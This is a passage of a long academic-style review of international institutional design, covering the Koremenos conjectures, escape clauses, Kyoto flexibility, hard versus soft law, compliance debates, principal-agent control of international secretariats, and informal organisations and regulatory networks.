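Flexibility also has drawbacks, which grow with the number of parties (F3) because each renegotiation involves more governments that can hold out for a bigger share. According to Koremenos and colleagues, commodity agreements with about forty members are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. A large group may do better with fixed rules, a clause that allows temporary exceptions, and a central monitor to stop members from abusing that clause.

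### What the companion studies found

In the table, 28 findings favour the conjectures, 25 of them clearly, and nine go against them, four of them clearly. The authors wrote the conjectures before the studies began and dropped only two afterwards, so they did not simply fit the theory to the cases.

The test was still fairly lenient. The editors asked contributors to focus on the conjectures most relevant to their research, which left most of the 128 possible combinations of study and conjecture unexamined. Two of the eight studies are mainly mathematical models. The studies also looked at institutions that exist, and Koremenos and colleagues concede that leaving out failed attempts at cooperation may bias the results.

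M1 failed in all three studies that addressed it. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that excluding polluters from an agreement on river pollution would defeat its purpose. On the Rhine, the Netherlands had to pay France, which was upstream and more powerful, to reduce its pollution. Koremenos and colleagues add that states rarely expel members from international institutions, so exclusion isn't much of a threat. Entry conditions seem to matter more for what they reveal about applicants. In Andrew Kydd's model of NATO enlargement, they are a test that uncommitted states will not bother to pass.

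The conjectures about uncertainty held in 13 of the 15 findings listed in the table (the article's text counts 14), compared with four out of eight for those about enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues conclude that scholars had often mistaken uncertainty for an enforcement problem. A government that can't see what its rival is doing will fear cheating even if the rival has little to gain from it. These findings make the need for information a better-supported reason to centralise than the need for punishment.

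Some of the exceptions show how hard the features are to measure. John Richards studied the postwar system for regulating air fares, in which all countries had to agree on the fares for major routes. He argued that governments dealt with uncertainty by keeping vetoes instead of centralising, which counts against C1 and C2. But the airlines' association had inspectors who fined companies for charging the wrong fare, so another researcher could reasonably have called the system centralised.

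James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war went against C4 for a different reason. Many of those tempted to break these rules are soldiers on the battlefield, and only their own armies can control them. Morrow also found that such treaties need to leave some suspected violations unpunished, because it is often impossible to establish what happened in combat. If the two sides retaliated for every suspected violation, they would soon be punishing each other for violations that never happened.

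### Why an escape clause should cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explores F1 and F2 using a mathematical model of escape clauses, which let a country suspend a commitment without violating the agreement. In the model, two governments would both benefit from lower trade barriers, but each also cares about its own firms' profits. Neither government can predict how much political influence the firms will have in future, because it varies with events such as a surge of imports that sets off heavy lobbying.

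Without an escape clause, the agreement has to survive the worst year the governments might face. Let B be the most that a government could gain by breaking the agreement for one period. As before, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff when both defect, although both are now averages over good and bad years. The condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ B/(B + R − P).

This is the threshold from the previous section, but with the largest possible temptation instead of the usual one. If a government falls below it, the agreement may survive ordinary years and then collapse permanently in a bad one.

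With an escape clause, a government can break the rule for one period, pay a penalty and return to cooperation with its reputation intact. It has to compare the gain from breaking the rule, the penalty, and the future benefits it would lose if the agreement ended. The table assumes that this loss would be 8. The numbers are invented, and in the full model the loss would depend on the penalty.

| Gain from breaking the rule this year | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
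|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Escapes and pays | Complies | Complies |
| 5 | Escapes and pays | Escapes and pays | Complies |
| 10 | Escapes and pays | Escapes and pays | Abandons the agreement |

With a penalty of 1, the agreement lasts, but the government does not comply in any of these years. With a penalty of 9, it complies until the pressure is severe and then leaves, because accepting the penalty would be worse for it than losing the agreement. With a penalty of 3, it complies when the pressure is low and stays in the agreement when the pressure is high.

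Rosendorff and Milner find that an escape clause can sustain cooperation however much governments discount the future, provided the penalty for using it is low enough. But an impatient government would need a very low penalty, and would then use the clause so often that little cooperation might remain.

A government pays the penalty without being forced, because the other members would otherwise treat the breach as cheating and retaliate. The central body only has to check that the penalty has been paid and tell the other members, so it needs good information but no power to coerce.

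Trade rules offer some evidence that the size of the penalty matters. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which carried a smaller penalty for the importing country, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators reduced the penalty for using the main clause by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years. They also banned "voluntary" export limits, which governments had been using to get around the clause.

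The comparison with arms control is weaker. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most of the SALT agreements have no clause for temporary suspension, though some arms control treaties allow withdrawal. They infer that leaders face less unpredictable domestic pressure over weapons than over trade, but they did not measure that pressure. Another explanation is that a country that built missiles during a year's suspension would still have them afterwards, and a modest penalty wouldn't undo the advantage.

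The model may also make agreement look too easy. Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses reduce the hard bargaining that worried Fearon, because a government stuck with poor terms can get relief later. But they assume two identical countries, which want the same penalty. In practice, a government that gives in easily to lobbies would want a lower penalty than one that doesn't, so the two would have to bargain over the penalty as well.

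### Testing flexibility in the climate negotiations

Most of this research compares a problem with the institution that followed. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, objected that a match between the two is weak evidence that one caused the other, and examined the climate negotiations of 1995 to 2001 to find out why governments wanted flexibility. If F1 is right, negotiators should have treated uncertainty as an obstacle, considered flexibility as a remedy and bargained over its form.

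Much of this happened before governments adopted the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for industrialised countries. Negotiators worried about how severe climate change would be, which regions it would affect and what different policies would cost. US government advisers recommended flexibility for this reason. The protocol set targets for five years at a time and required reviews based on the latest science, which every delegation's proposal had asked for. Countries could also choose how to meet their targets, whether by cutting emissions at home, planting forests, paying for projects abroad or buying credits from other countries. Thompson calls this "means flexibility". The European Union wanted a list of mandatory policies instead, but most other delegations resisted.

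After 1997 the rules became more flexible still, but mainly for other reasons. Governments had a clearer idea of what compliance would cost, and those facing high costs wanted easier terms. These governments gained leverage when the United States pulled out in March 2001. The protocol could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 percent of industrialised countries' emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent, so without the Americans, Russia could block the protocol on its own. Russia threatened not to ratify, and the other parties raised its yearly allowance for carbon absorbed by forests from 17.6 million tonnes to 33 million. The concessions to Russia and others weakened the average target from 5.2 percent below 1990 levels to about 2 percent below.

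Cost and bargaining power were the main causes of the later changes, but only the negotiating record shows this. Anyone who read only the final texts would count the changes as another success for F1, because flexibility had increased and there was still plenty of uncertainty.

Even the earlier phase is less clear than Thompson suggests. One participant recalled that the American case for trading emissions credits was a flexibility argument "intertwined with a costs argument". Thompson replies that cost can't explain the outcome because the European Union accepted the strictest target while trying to restrict the cheapest ways of meeting it. But he also notes, when discussing the later talks, that the Europeans had little forest to claim credit for and were well placed to cut emissions at home. Restricting the alternatives may therefore have suited them.

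Governments also used uncertainty as a tactic. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Kuwait called for more study before negotiations began, and oil exporters increasingly stressed the gaps in the science as a binding treaty came closer. An analyst applying F1 or C2 should therefore check a government's claims of uncertainty against other evidence.

Thompson proposes a refinement. Uncertainty that affects all states, such as doubt about the basic science, should lead them to allow changes to the rules themselves. Uncertainty that affects some states more than others should lead them to let individual members adjust. The idea is plausible, but he drew it from the climate case, so it needs testing on other cases.

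### Wendt's and Duffield's objections

The editors invited Alexander Wendt, a critic of rational choice explanations, to respond to the project in the same journal issue. Koremenos and colleagues report him as arguing that governments sometimes adopt a rule because they think it is right, without calculating the benefits. He noted that human rights law contains no exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied with a random sample of 149 international agreements, in which 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of economic ones. These figures counter the suggestion that human rights agreements are generally rigid, but they don't show why governments included the clauses, so Wendt could still be right about their motives.

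Wendt also objected that the project treats uncertainty as if states could list every possible outcome and assign each a probability. The authors accepted this. They think flexibility and centralisation would probably help with deeper uncertainty too, but they did not design the conjectures for it. C2 and F1 are therefore educated guesses when governments face a new technology whose possible effects they can't list.

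Wendt also argued that the project explains past choices but is of limited use for making future ones, which he compared to driving with the rear-view mirror. The authors rejected this, arguing that nobody can test a theory against choices that haven't happened yet. That seems fair, as long as the new problem resembles the old ones.

They conceded more about effectiveness, agreeing that a design that follows their principles could still fail. But they argued that their success in explaining designs indirectly supports the assumption that the designs work. The later climate talks undermine that argument, because governments there chose flexibility largely to make their own obligations cheaper to meet.

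Thompson reports John Duffield's objection that almost every international issue involves some uncertainty, so a researcher who looks for it will find it. Thompson adds that nearly every institution also has some flexibility. Finding both in the same case is therefore weak evidence that they are linked.

How Koremenos and colleagues framed the conjectures is part of a reply. They predict that more uncertainty will lead to more flexibility, which is a claim about degree and could turn out to be false. But testing it requires comparing many institutions, or following one closely as the problem changes, and most of the companion studies did neither.

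The conjectures are more useful for deciding what to examine than for predicting what governments will do. The reasoning behind C1 and C2 is a good reason to consider a shared source of information whenever states can't see one another's behaviour or don't understand the problem. F1 has the most support in the companion studies, but given Thompson's findings, an analyst should also ask who would save money from the flexibility. M1 should apply only where members can exclude outsiders from the benefits and don't need those outsiders to change their behaviour.

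## What a treaty and an independent staff add, and what they cost

Two proposals for the same body can contain identical rules but differ in whether the rules are law and whether anyone besides the governments has authority to apply them. Making the rules law helps when states doubt each other's promises, and delegating authority helps when governments can't do a job themselves or when nobody would trust any single government to do it for the rest.

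### How law makes a promise more credible

A government's commitment is credible if other states have good reason to expect the government to keep it even when doing so becomes inconvenient. Making the commitment legally binding can strengthen that expectation through ratification, domestic law and reputation.

Ratification is how a state formally accepts a treaty, usually after its legislature has approved it. A government that wins this approval has shown that the treaty has enough support at home, which makes it harder to plead domestic opposition later. Some binding agreements don't go through this process. In the United States, "treaty" means only an agreement that the Senate has approved, but presidents conclude many others with authorisation from Congress and some on their own authority. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that international law counts all of these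 as treaties. Other governments may reasonably put less trust in an agreement that rests on one president's signature.

Preparing for a treaty can also make it easier to carry out. Before negotiating the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department cleared its position with nine other parts of the government, so agencies that might have resisted the commitment had a chance to shape it first. Negotiators may have to run the agreement later, which gives them a reason to promise only what they can deliver.

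In the United States and many other countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law. Officials then tend to follow it as they follow other rules, and a colleague who wants to break it openly has to persuade them. Domestic courts can sometimes enforce it too.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate the effect on reputation with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a missile defence system, and the United States would have responded with a system of its own or some other military or political move. Building one in breach of the treaty, they argue, would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship and made cooperation difficult for a long time.

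Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, is less confident that reputation keeps states to their agreements. The reputational damage from a breach is limited and hard to predict, and even the prospect of a complete loss of reputation may not deter a state. Third countries often can't see what happened, and without a neutral judge the injured state can't prove that the other was at fault. Governments can also try to contain the damage by claiming that one broken promise has no bearing on their other commitments. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States often broke its treaties with Native American nations and tried to treat those treaties as a different category from its agreements with European states.

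### Why governments still avoid binding terms

Governments often negotiate detailed agreements and then leave them hard to enforce, which would look foolish in a contract between companies. The Basel Committee's capital standards for banks are not a treaty, most treaties have no compulsory procedure for settling disputes, and monitoring is often weak or missing. Guzman calls treaties "hard law" and agreements that states have deliberately left non-binding "soft law". (Abbott and colleagues use "hard" more narrowly.) Treaties, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all give states more to lose by breaking an agreement, so one might expect states to use them whenever they can.

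Guzman's explanation is that international penalties usually destroy value instead of transferring it. If a company breaks a contract and pays 8 in damages, the other company receives 8. If a government breaks a treaty and suffers reputational damage worth 8, the injured government gets little or nothing. A stronger agreement therefore makes a breach less likely but more wasteful when it happens, and governments weigh both effects before they sign.

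An invented example shows how this can favour soft law. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in total to two states if both comply and nothing if either breaks it. Let *p* be the chance of a breach and *L* the two states' combined loss from the penalties that follow. The agreement's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − *pL*.

| Form | Chance of breach | Joint loss from penalties | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
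| Soft law | 30% | 2 | 6.4 |
| Treaty that deters most breaches | 10% | 8 | 8.2 |
| Treaty that deters few breaches | 25% | 8 | 5.5 |

The treaty is the better choice here only if it reduces the chance of a breach from 30 percent to below 20 percent. If governments expect domestic pressure to make them break the rule whether or not it is binding, they would do better with soft law.

The calculation includes only the two parties, although other states benefit from learning who breaks their word. Penalties also don't have to be pure waste, since compensation under the main GATT escape clause went to the injured exporters. Guzman acknowledges that states could agree to pay money damages but almost never do. He doesn't try to explain why, and he leaves formal tests of his theory to later work.

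A government can accept a treaty without taking on a demanding commitment. Guzman credits Kal Raustiala with the observation that states can trade an agreement's legal form against its substance. Negotiators who insist on a binding text may get one by weakening what it requires. In that case, a precise standard with no legal force might have had more effect.

Treaties are also hard to update. Amendments usually need their own ratification, and a dissatisfied party can block or avoid them. Chayes and Chayes describe several ways around this, most of which involve giving a body some authority. The IMF's treaty lets its governing board interpret the text, and the board used this power to settle whether the Fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. The International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt operational and safety rules by vote. Under many treaties that grant this kind of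 power, the rules bind every member, though a member can often opt out. States that refuse to delegate any authority may therefore be stuck with the original text.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

Guzman assumes that treaties influence states more than soft law does, but this is hard to verify. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes reply that, as far as they know, nobody has produced evidence for this, and that it isn't clear how anyone would count compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the violations against the compliance.

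They nevertheless recommend assuming that states tend to comply. Governments rarely have time to reweigh the advantages and disadvantages of every rule, so they usually follow the ones they have. They also helped write the treaty, so it should suit their interests to some degree, and they generally accept that they ought to obey the law. On this view, most breaches result from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that a government can't control, rather than from calculated cheating.

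This became known as the "managerial" school. Its members prefer to deal with breaches by settling disputes, giving technical and financial help, and making it easier to see what each state does. They think sanctions are too costly and hard to organise to be much use.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt this shows that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them.

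Downs and colleagues therefore look at the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they didn't cooperate. As the agreed tariff cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5 percent cut is stable if each country responds to cheating by abandoning the agreement for two periods. The largest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37 percent, which requires abandoning the agreement forever.

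If this is right, agreements without enforcement should mostly be shallow. Cold War arms control broadly fits this prediction. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. High compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of what states would do under tighter ones. Downs and colleagues also cite two studies suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

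The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe is harder for them to explain. They suggest that it and other deep arms cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system that would otherwise have kept building weapons no longer exists. But the two superpowers signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The treaty also provided for on-site inspections, so it is better evidence that states can cooperate without central punishment than without verification.

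Evidence from trade supports Downs and colleagues more clearly. In the Uruguay Round, governments both reduced trade barriers much further and strengthened enforcement. Many earlier breaches, such as European subsidies to oilseed producers and Japanese limits on imported beef, also look deliberate. Governments broke the rules to satisfy domestic lobbies, and clearer wording or technical help would not have removed that motive.

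Chayes and Chayes write that governments may refuse strict rules and settle for looser ones if they doubt that others will comply, which is the selection effect that worries Downs and colleagues. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do next. Chayes and Chayes see a loose agreement as a possible start to more serious work, while Downs and colleagues doubt that states can cooperate much more deeply without better enforcement.

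Neither argument measures how much a treaty changes behaviour. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) says the study of compliance had been marginal since the Second World War because realist approaches dominated international relations. In a 2000 paper, Beth Simmons tested the effect of a treaty commitment using Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. Members that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Other members can keep their restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no fixed end date, so researchers can compare the two groups.

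Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for economic conditions. She attributed this to reputation. Competitive pressure from markets seemed to matter more than pressure from the Fund, and governments were more likely to comply when others in their region did.

Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the countries that accepted the obligation might have behaved differently from the others even without it. Suppose half of 100 countries accept an obligation that has no effect. Of the 50 that accept, 40 have market-friendly governments, and of the 50 that don't, 10 do. If 10 percent of market-friendly governments restrict payments and 60 percent of the others do, 10 of the countries that accepted will have restrictions, against 25 of those that didn't. The obligation will appear to cut the number of countries with restrictions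 by 60 percent.

Governments' market-friendliness and political will are hard to measure, so von Stein could not simply compare governments that were similar in these respects. She instead used a statistical model that estimated the decision to accept Article VIII together with the later decision to comply, to allow for unmeasured causes of both. She concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments and mostly screened them, separating those already inclined to comply from the rest.

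Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They criticised von Stein's model for relying on strong statistical assumptions, and instead matched countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that hadn't. They still found a substantial difference. But matching can only account for measured factors, so it can't rule out a hidden difference in political will. The treaty's effect could therefore be anywhere from very small to substantial. Even the higher estimates come from a field where investors can punish a government that breaks its word, and few security agreements have anything similar.

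If treaties mostly screen governments rather than change their behaviour, they are still useful for finding out which governments can be relied on. But they will do little to restrain a government that would otherwise misbehave, and such governments are often the reason for proposing a treaty.

### What centralisation and independence each permit

Abbott and Snidal identify centralisation and independence as the two key properties of the formal organisations to which states delegate work. Centralisation saves effort and gives everyone the same information. Independence makes the results easier to accept, because the people producing them don't answer to a single government with a stake in them.

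A small office that only publishes governments' figures in a common format needs little independence. If governments suspect each other of hiding things, the office's staff need the freedom to question the figures and to publish conclusions a member dislikes. A powerful state might have better data than any international office, but its rivals would have good reason to doubt what it chose to release.

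Inspection depends on both centralisation and independence. If twenty states each inspected all the others, they would need 380 inspection arrangements, while a central inspectorate would need only twenty, one for each state. A government may also admit independent international inspectors where it would refuse officials from a rival's defence ministry. It will still worry that inspectors could pass secrets to their home countries, so the body needs rules on confidentiality and on who can take part in each inspection.

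Independence matters most when a body has to judge disputes. Under GATT, a panel of experts could rule against a government, but either party could block the ruling and any retaliation. Members authorised retaliation only once in GATT's history. The main change under the WTO was that the losing government could no longer block a ruling on its own. A panel report takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it.

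States can also pool money, equipment or expertise, which spreads the cost and avoids duplication. An independent staff can lend pooled money according to published criteria, and a borrower may find conditions from an international fund easier to accept than the same conditions from a single powerful lender. Contributors lose some control, because the fund may lend to a country they would have refused.

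Abbott and Snidal add that formal organisations can represent a wider community, which lets states develop shared values and enforce commitments in that community's name. An official who speaks for the whole membership can criticise a government in a way that no single rival state could.

### How governments control the staff

Principal-agent theory explains what can go wrong after states delegate authority. The principal grants the authority, and the agent uses it. Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney have applied the theory to international organisations, where the member states are usually the principals and the staff or judges are the agents.

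States may delegate to obtain expertise, to get proposals that break a deadlock, or to have someone settle their disputes. They may also want to make it harder for themselves to break commitments. A government that expects future pressure to break a trade rule can make its promise more credible by letting independent judges interpret the rule.

The agent may then depart from what its principals wanted. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish two forms of this, according to Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*. "Shirking" is failing to put effort into the assigned work, as when an inspector skips a difficult site. "Slippage" is shifting policy towards the agent's own preferences, as when an inspector examines activities outside the agreement because she considers them dangerous.

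Governments can reduce both risks before the body starts work by limiting its mandate to certain issues, giving it only some tools, and setting procedures for using them. Cortell and Peterson consider the most important procedural question to be whether staff can use their tools without specific prior approval from the members. Even a broad mandate gives staff little freedom if they have to ask permission before each step.

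Budgets also limit what staff can do. Members that approve money every year can cut off an unwelcome programme, but they can also punish the organisation for an accurate report. A longer funding cycle or an agreed formula for contributions makes such punishment harder, but also weakens members' control over waste.

Appointments let governments check candidates' competence and political leanings. Cortell and Peterson suggest that officials on loan from member governments are less likely than permanent professional staff to develop a shared outlook of their own. Governments worried about an overactive secretariat might therefore prefer officials on loan, but other members may then doubt that the secretariat's work is neutral.

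A government can also disable a body by blocking appointments to it. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, that the Appellate Body had too few members to take new cases. A government that lost before a panel could then appeal to a body that couldn't hear the case. This gave governments back much of the power to block rulings that they had lost when the WTO replaced GATT.

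Members can also review the staff's work after the fact. Reporting requirements reduce the staff's information advantage over governments, and a second body, such as an auditor, can check the staff's work. These controls are weaker when members disagree, and how much weaker depends on the voting rules. If overturning a decision requires unanimity, a staff backed by one government can keep a policy that all the others oppose.

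Tight control by member states can defeat the purpose of delegating. Other states believe an inspector's report or a judge's ruling partly because the government concerned couldn't dictate it. Members can reasonably supervise technical support closely, but for inspection and adjudication they may do better to define the mandate narrowly and then not interfere with individual findings.

### When staff follow the mandate and still fail

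Principal-agent theory usually assumes that staff and governments want different things, and many versions assume that staff want more money or authority. Cortell and Peterson criticise this approach because it explains little about where staff preferences come from. They draw on Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who treat international organisations as bureaucracies with their own cultures. In this account, professional training shapes what officials notice and which solutions they consider proper, and officials may go beyond their instructions because they believe the mandate requires it.

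Cortell and Peterson give the World Health Organization (WHO) as one example. Before the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the WHO did not issue travel warnings and had no authority to enter a country to check whether its government was following established practices for controlling disease. Its medical professionals initiated changes in both areas, with the support of some member states. This is slippage under a strict principal-agent account, but someone who thought that governments had given the WHO too few powers might say its staff were doing their job properly.

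Barnett and Finnemore also explained in a 1999 article why bureaucracies can fail while working as designed. Organisations use general rules to treat similar cases alike, but officials may then apply a standard solution where it doesn't fit. They can come to care more about following a procedure than about the result. Repeated exceptions can start to seem normal, and specialists who mostly talk to each other may miss evidence that outsiders would notice.

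These failures need different remedies than shirking and slippage do. A finance ministry that suspects waste can cut the budget, but a smaller budget won't make officials question a bad assumption. Extra reporting requirements may make matters worse if staff come to treat the reports as the goal. Outside reviewers with different training, evaluations based on results, and channels for junior staff to challenge standard methods would probably be more useful.

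Governments can mistake compliance for success. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its commission's quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Better inspection would not have prevented the crash.

### Signs that a proposal has bought the wrong thing

A draft treaty needs to explain how other parties would discover a breach, because stronger legal language won't help if they can't. Detection doesn't have to depend on an international inspectorate, as the 1963 test-ban treaty showed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the number and size of warships, but Downs and colleagues cite evidence that Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Two American aircraft carriers were also closer to 36,000 tons than to the 33,000-ton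 limit.

Drafters should examine a secretariat's powers as closely as its size. Before SARS, the WHO had medical experts but no right to enter a country and check what its government was doing. More experts would have improved its analysis of the information governments chose to provide, but they could not have obtained the rest. If a body is supposed to verify anything, the draft treaty should specify which places, records and people its staff can reach, how much notice they must give, and what happens if a government refuses. A promise to "cooperate with the secretariat" lets the government under suspicion decide all of these terms.

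Even when American officials knew about or suspected Japan's naval violations, domestic politics prevented an effective response. Negotiators should therefore decide who receives a finding against a member, who can block its publication, and which responses members may take without a further vote.

Some proposals include more than the problem requires, such as inspectors for a pure coordination problem, or a court for a dispute where governments have not yet agreed on any rule for it to apply. A binding agreement can also be redundant if its limits match what the parties already planned to do. Comparing the draft with their existing programmes before signing will usually reveal this.

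## When an informal arrangement serves governments better

Governments that intend to keep a promise may still have good reasons to leave it out of a treaty. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. He argued that governments choose them to avoid making formal and visible pledges, to get around the political obstacles to ratification, to agree quickly and quietly, and to be able to change or abandon the deal later. Informal agreements can be used even when the stakes are very high, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with one.

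Lipson counts everything from oral deals to detailed executive agreements as informal, but he points out that international law treats virtually all of them as binding. For him, the main difference between treaties and informal agreements is that a government that signs a treaty visibly stakes the country's reputation on keeping it.

SALT II shows how this ambiguity can be useful. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan complained in May 1982 that SALT II legitimised an arms race, then confirmed the State Department's position later that month. The policy kept some limits in place without a Senate vote, which the treaty might have lost.

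But Reagan left it unclear which parts of SALT II the United States would observe, and neither Congress nor the courts had to follow his policy. When he accused the Soviet Union in 1985 of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, he could reserve the right to respond without having to withdraw from the treaty.

### Six advantages and what they cost

Lipson was explaining single agreements. In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) ask why states use informal organisations, whose members also meet regularly. They argue that states do so to stay flexible, protect their sovereignty, keep close control of information, act fast at low initial cost, minimise bureaucracy, and manage uncertainty in a crisis. Their explanation starts from what states need, as rational design theory does. Roger disputes such accounts and looks to domestic politics instead. Even if Vabulas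 and Snidal are right, each advantage means giving up something that a formal organisation could provide.

Members of an informal group don't have to plan for every contingency, because they can revise their agreement at the next meeting. This flexibility also weakens their commitments, which makes it harder for others to plan ahead. For example, a country is unlikely to dismantle its missiles because of a communiqué that its rival may reinterpret next year.

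A treaty can provide some flexibility too. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but West Germany, Italy and others did not want to commit permanently when they couldn't predict its effects on their security or their nuclear industries. The compromise was a term of 25 years from 1970, with reviews planned every five years and a conference at the end to decide on an extension. In 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely. They had been legally bound throughout the long trial period. The need for flexibility is therefore a strong argument against a treaty only if the rules will have to change often or at unpredictable times.

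Informal bodies also protect sovereignty, because they have no independent staff or judges who could act against a member's wishes. But this leaves nobody neutral to inspect, judge or report. Vabulas and Snidal wrote in their 2011 draft that demand for enforcement may be weak because states have little reason to cheat, because cheating wouldn't harm anyone else, or because states won't accept an outside observer in a sensitive area. The last reason explains why states choose an informal body, but it isn't evidence that the body will work.

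Control of information matters most when publicity would do harm. Intelligence services from about 19 countries reportedly exchange secrets through the Club de Berne, an informal group founded in 1971. When financial markets fell in August 2011, G20 officials discussed the fall in an unannounced conference call and published neither an agenda nor minutes. Finance officials can speak more frankly about a weak bank if they know their words won't start a run on it.

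Formal reporting rules give all members the same information and let parliaments and the public check what their governments have promised. Informal groups can choose to be open, and some admit outsiders more readily than formal bodies do, but their members share only what they want to. This is enough when governments are pooling research or warning each other about a common threat, but not when one needs to know whether its rival is cheating, since the rival will withhold that information.

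Informal bodies are also quick and easy to set up, because governments can skip the final clauses and the ratification. Later decisions may take more work. Members of an informal group can still conclude a binding agreement, but Vabulas and Snidal note that they then have to renegotiate it whenever it needs changing, because the group has no legal framework for gradual amendments. A formal organisation has standing rules for making decisions. As an invented example, suppose a formal organisation takes 100 units of effort to found and 2 for each decision, while an informal group takes 10 to start and 8 for each decision. The informal group takes less effort overall until the fifteenth decision, when the totals are equal, and more after that.

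A small bureaucracy saves money and gives governments less reason to fear that officials will pursue their own goals. The Alliance of Small Island States, which represents countries threatened by rising seas, has worked from the UN offices of whichever member chairs it. Arrangements like this are adequate for preparing meetings, combining information and agreeing on common positions, but they are poor for running continuous operations because each new chair has to learn the job and may want to change the agenda.

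A formal organisation can be small, however. When Vabulas and Snidal compiled their examples, the secretariat of the fisheries organisation for the north-west Atlantic had nine full-time staff and the Atlantic tuna commission had 27. A government that worries about bureaucracy may only need to insist on a narrow mandate and a small budget.

In a crisis, leaders may have to act before a formal organisation can complete its usual procedures. Cho and Kelly, in *Promises and Perils of New Global Governance*, describe how the G20 acted as a coordinating executive during and after the 2008 financial crisis. It set priorities and worked through the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, and through formal organisations including the IMF and the World Trade Organization. The G20 lacks the money, trained staff and established procedures that formal organisations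 have, so its speed was useful largely because other bodies could carry out what its members had agreed. An emergency summit would be less useful in a field without such bodies.

### How regulators cooperate without a treaty

Transgovernmental networks can save even more time, because specialists can work together without waiting for their leaders to meet. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, describes how police investigators, financial regulators, judges and legislators exchange information and coordinate their work across borders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, financial regulators worked together to find and freeze terrorist assets, and law enforcement officials shared information about suspects. Slaughter thinks governments underuse such networks.

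Sharing information is the simplest thing informal networks do. Suppose a securities regulator suspects that a trader has hidden illegal profits in a foreign bank. A request through diplomatic channels could take months. If the two countries' regulators have already agreed on how to handle such requests, an investigator can contact her counterpart directly. The counterpart has a reason to help because he will probably need a similar favour one day.

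Regulators can also copy each other's rules without a treaty. In a 2002 study of networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala found that regulators with large home markets, especially American regulators, often "exported" their rules to other countries through training and advice. A smaller country's regulator saves the effort of designing its own system, and the country's companies find it easier to do business in the larger market. But the smaller country mostly adopts rules that someone else wrote, which may not suit it.

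Repeated contact builds trust. Slaughter quotes Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, on the need for programmes where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems". Officials who have worked together for years know whether a foreign agency protects confidential files and whether its figures are reliable. If an agency leaks, others soon stop sending it anything sensitive.

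Raustiala expected networks to supplement treaties more often than replace them. They can help officials carry out a treaty, or build common practice on a subject that no treaty covers yet.

### Verdier's objection

Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, argues that the decentralisation, informality and specialisation that attract Slaughter and others to networks also limit what networks can achieve. Networks can handle coordination problems, but in his view they fail when states seriously disagree over which rule to adopt or have strong incentives to break it.

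A banking supervisor answers to her own government and legislature, so she is unlikely to accept a rule that would lose her country's banks a lot of business. Trade negotiators could offer her country a concession on another product in return, but a group of supervisors can bargain only over banking rules. If she accepts the rule and then applies it loosely, the group has no court to judge her and no penalty to impose.

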